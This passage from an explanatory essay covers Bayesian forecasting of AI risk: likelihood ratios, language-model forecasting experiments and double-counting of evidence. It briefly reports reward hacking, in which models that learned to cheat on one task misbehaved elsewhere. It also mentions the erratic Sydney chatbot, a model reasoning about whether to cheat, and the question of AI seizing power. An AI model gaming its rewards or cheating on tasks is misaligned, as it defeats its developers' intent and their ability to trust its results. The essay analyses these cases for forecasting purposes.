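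Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a language model to approximate likelihood ratios in a similar way. A forecasting system searched the web for evidence on 80 questions with known answers, using filters to keep out anything published after the forecast date. For each set of search results, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the answer was yes, and separately how typical they would be if it was no. Murphy added 0.5 to each score, so that a zero would not produce an infinite ratio, and used the ratio of the two as an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Murphy also asked the model for the ratio directly, but the answers were inflated and often favoured the wrong side.

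Even with separate ratings, the ratios were too strong to use without adjustment, partly because different searches can turn up overlapping evidence. The most accurate version raised each ratio to the power of 0.35, which turns a ratio of 3 into about 1.5. It scored 65.7 on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. A model that revised its forecast and notes after each search, without a formula, scored 70.4 on the same evidence. Murphy chose the power of 0.35 using the same 80 questions, so the 65.7 is probably a little too high.

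These results come from a language model answering short-term questions, and people may do better or worse. They are still a reason to estimate the two probabilities separately instead of guessing a ratio, and to be suspicious when several small pieces of evidence add up to a large total. They also suggest that writing out a formula doesn't guarantee a better forecast than careful judgement.

Forecasters can't calibrate the ratio for human evolution this way, because they can't compare many planets. But they can test themselves on other single cases, such as the real conflicts that Green and Armstrong gave their experts. If their ratios turn out to be twice as strong as they should be on a decibel scale, they could halve the decibels they assign to evolution, which would turn a ratio of 3 into about 1.7.

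### Evidence from AI systems themselves

People forecasting AI also have evidence from AI systems, which can change how much weight the human case deserves. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with an urn that contains two red marbles and one black marble. Someone draws a marble and puts it aside without looking. The chance that it is red is 2/3. They then draw a second marble, which is black, so the first must be red. The second draw changed what we should believe about the first without physically affecting it.

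Similarly, an experiment on AI can't affect human prehistory, but it can change how probable the human outcome should seem. If D stands for the direct evidence a forecaster already has, the ratio they need is:

P(S | G and D) / P(S | not-G and D)

#### The same lesson twice

AI developers train systems by rewarding them for high scores, and a system sometimes raises its score without doing what the developers wanted, which is known as *reward hacking*. In experiments published in 2025, some models that had learned to cheat on one kind of task went on to misbehave in unrelated ones. This looks like evidence that selecting systems by their results usually produces goals far from the intended ones. People cite human evolution for the same claim.

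Suppose that if this claim is true, both the human outcome and the spread of cheating were certain. If it is false, suppose there is a 50% chance that learners have a milder tendency to pick up crude habits, which would also have made both certain. Otherwise, each had an independent 20% chance. Each observation then had a 60% chance if the claim is false (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The chance of seeing both if the claim is false was 52% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the combined ratio is only 1.9, compared with 2.8 from multiplying the two separate ratios. Someone who already knows about the experiments should therefore give the human outcome a ratio of about 1.15 (0.60 / 0.52) instead of 1.7.

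The order in which someone considers the evidence doesn't affect the total. A forecaster who starts with evolution can give it the full 1.7, but must then give the experiments only 1.15.

Optimists can double-count evidence too. The LessWrong essay on updating gives the hypothetical example of a theory of AI under which developers were unlikely to be able to control language models by training them on human feedback. The success of this training was evidence against the theory. But after that success, almost any theory would predict that other ways of steering the same models would work as well. Each new paper on such a method is therefore weak evidence against the theory, even though it can feel like another defeat.

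#### Trends in capability

Direct evidence about AI can also make the human case less important. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests to track how the capabilities of leading models change over time. A record like this is evidence about whether AI capabilities will jump, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with apes.

Suppose a forecaster concludes from years of measurements that a sudden jump in AI has a 15% chance if intelligence generally has a threshold, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The human case, with its likelihood ratio of 1.4, then raises the forecast from 11.5% to 11.9%. With the original chances of 60% and 10%, it raised the forecast from 25% to 29%, because the forecast depended much more on whether there is a threshold.

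A trend can't rule out a threshold beyond anything yet measured. And if progress speeds up, the forecaster has to ask what else could have caused that, just as with the human rise. Developers might have spent more on computing power or found a better way to train models. With AI, though, researchers can look for the missing comparison by training similar models with different amounts of computing power and checking whether capability rises smoothly or jumps.

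#### Counting the successes

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, complained that some people update a lot on failures of alignment and not at all on successes. Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved strangely, alarmed many people. If Sydney was evidence that alignment is hard, every chatbot that doesn't behave like Sydney is evidence in the other direction.

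One success can count for less than one failure. Suppose a new chatbot has a 20% chance of behaving like Sydney if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if it is easy, the same figures as in Bennett's smoking gun. A failure multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 4, and a success multiplies them by 0.84, so about eight independent successes cancel one failure. The successes probably aren't independent, since developers train many of these chatbots in similar ways, so it would take more than eight.

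Carlsmith finds it plausible that training will give AI systems strange motives. One of his examples is a model whose written reasoning kept returning to odd phrases about "illusions" and "marinade" while it considered whether to cheat. But he argues that a system that is strange in some situations won't necessarily be strange in the ones that matter, or in a way that leads it to seize power. An image classifier can mistake an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable on ordinary photographs. So evidence that AI systems have unintended goals shouldn't raise a forecast of catastrophe as much as it raises a forecast of unintended goals.

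He also points out that AI systems plausibly learn concepts such as good and bad from human writing, so training can build on them, whereas animals didn't necessarily have any concept of genetic fitness. A forecaster who finds this convincing should lower the probability that AI goals will end up far from the intended ones, even if selection by results generally has that effect. If that probability falls from 60% to 40%, and the likelihood ratio for human evolution is the illustrative 3 used earlier, the evolution analogy raises the forecast from 19% to 27% instead of from 25% to 38%.
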